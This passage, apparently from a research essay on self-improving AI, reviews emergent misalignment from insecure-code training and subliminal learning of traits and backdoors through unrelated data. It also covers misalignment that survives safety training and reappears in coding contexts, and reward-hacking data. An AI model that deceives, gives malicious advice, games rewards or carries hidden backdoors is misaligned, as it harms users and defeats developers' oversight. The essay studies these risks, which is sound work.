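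One participant thought existing language models mostly optimize by imitating. Having them imitate a person solving a hard problem is a much easier way to get the solution than setting a prediction task that can't be done without it. The participant took each stronger model that still worked this way as weak evidence that any change would come later.

Another participant expected the change to come as networks grow. A human brain is very complicated to describe directly, but a system that understood how evolution and the environment shape people could work out some of its features. If training favors simple descriptions, it might favor a reasoning agent over a direct imitation. The participant couldn't say which ability would mark the change. A third participant pointed out that a short description can take a huge amount of computing to use, and a network has only a limited amount. If computing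 is the tighter limit, training would favor direct imitation.

Evidence from current models can't settle whether future ones will contain a hidden planner. Optimization can also happen outside the model, in the code it writes. Even without a hidden planner, a model imitating an engineer can write a training script that calls `optimizer.step()`, and when run, that script will search for weights that earn a high reward.

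### When the likely author is another AI

The hopeful argument assumes that the model is predicting a person. As models write a growing share of public code, it may instead be predicting another AI. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this "highly unsafe" because the predicted AI may itself be unsafe. They argue that this matters even if the predictor isn't superhuman, just as nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would.

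Researchers who tested GPT-3.5 treated a prompt as evidence about where a text came from. When they gave the model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labeled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote an introduction to a supposed solution. The label changed what kind of document the model predicted, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the new text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

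Code can provide similar evidence. A prompt might contain 5,000 lines of tidy code and a log showing that they took one afternoon, a combination 100 times as likely from an AI as from a person. An ideal predictor would put the chance of an AI author at about 50 percent if AI wrote 1 percent of the training code, and at about 98 percent if AI wrote 30 percent. For now, a predictor that infers an AI author would mostly reproduce an older model's habits and bugs. The problem would be much more serious if some of the code came from a capable AI with harmful goals.

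Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the model to predict people working without AI. Developers could label training text with its date and source, then ask for code from a trusted author. But a prompt for code from 2018 should produce what programmers could write in 2018, and if the prompt asks for code better than anyone could have written, an AI becomes the more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point, that predictions about the present can't draw out an ability nobody has yet. This limits the remedy for self-improvement, which eventually requires code better than people write.

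### Insecure code and behavior outside programming

Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models on insecure code that the prompts had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how the models could then give malicious advice, behave deceptively or express harmful preferences on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the prompts requested for educational purposes had this effect.

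The educational examples suggest that the flaws alone don't cause the effect. One explanation is that the model learns what the examples imply about their author. Someone who slips a security hole into code without being asked may well be malicious, and a malicious person gives bad advice on other subjects too. This fits the view of a model as a mixture of authors. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers attribute the effect to a "misaligned persona" already present in the model or to features of the training process, and the question remains open.

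*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models and found that larger ones generally changed more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, changed the most. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights barely changed, and one with 20 billion moved slightly in the opposite direction. The correlation comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about differences among smaller ones.

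The measurements are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the result changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual test also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. This is especially a problem for self-improvement loops, because training on poor code could plausibly cause both.

A developer who noticed the problem might try to correct it with further training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After all 10,000, one GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With a system prompt about coding, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions, though still with low probability. A coding agent may therefore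 pass a general safety test but behave worse when coding.

These experiments use much narrower data than ordinary training does. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Public code has always included insecure programs among many others, so the insecure code that models add may do much less harm than it did in the experiments. But the same paper reports that researchers have reproduced the effect with examples of reward hacking, which a self-improvement loop with a faulty verifier would collect and train on.

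### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out harmful code may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits from data that appears to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out their method:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a prompt telling it to love cats.
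2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on the requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about subjects related to the trait.

The student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, even though its training data never mentions cats. A typical follow-up, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), filtered out the teacher's responses that visibly referred to the trait, trained a student on 10,000 examples and tested it with 50 questions.

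*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the original explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

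Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers can move the student toward the teacher's weights and perhaps its other traits. This calculation applies to a teacher altered by training, but when a prompt supplies the trait, the teacher's weights may be identical to the student's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues showing that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the network's internal values, and that the student learns a similar vector.

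Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the models to have the same starting point. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that it does, unless similar training data leads networks to develop the relevant structures independently. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reported that the effect doesn't require the same initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Separately trained networks may therefore develop enough common structure for the effect to occur.

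*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The paper covers only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation holds generally, a loop that trains all of a successor's weights may be much less exposed to the effect.

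For code, the risk depends on whether ordinary choices can carry a trait. In the number experiments, the trait passed mainly through the few positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Removing those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer. The equivalent in a program might be a choice between the variable names `loss` and `batch_loss`, which no test of the program's behavior would detect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites evidence that backdoors (hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input) can pass between models in this way.

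Checking the student for the teacher's known traits may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own.
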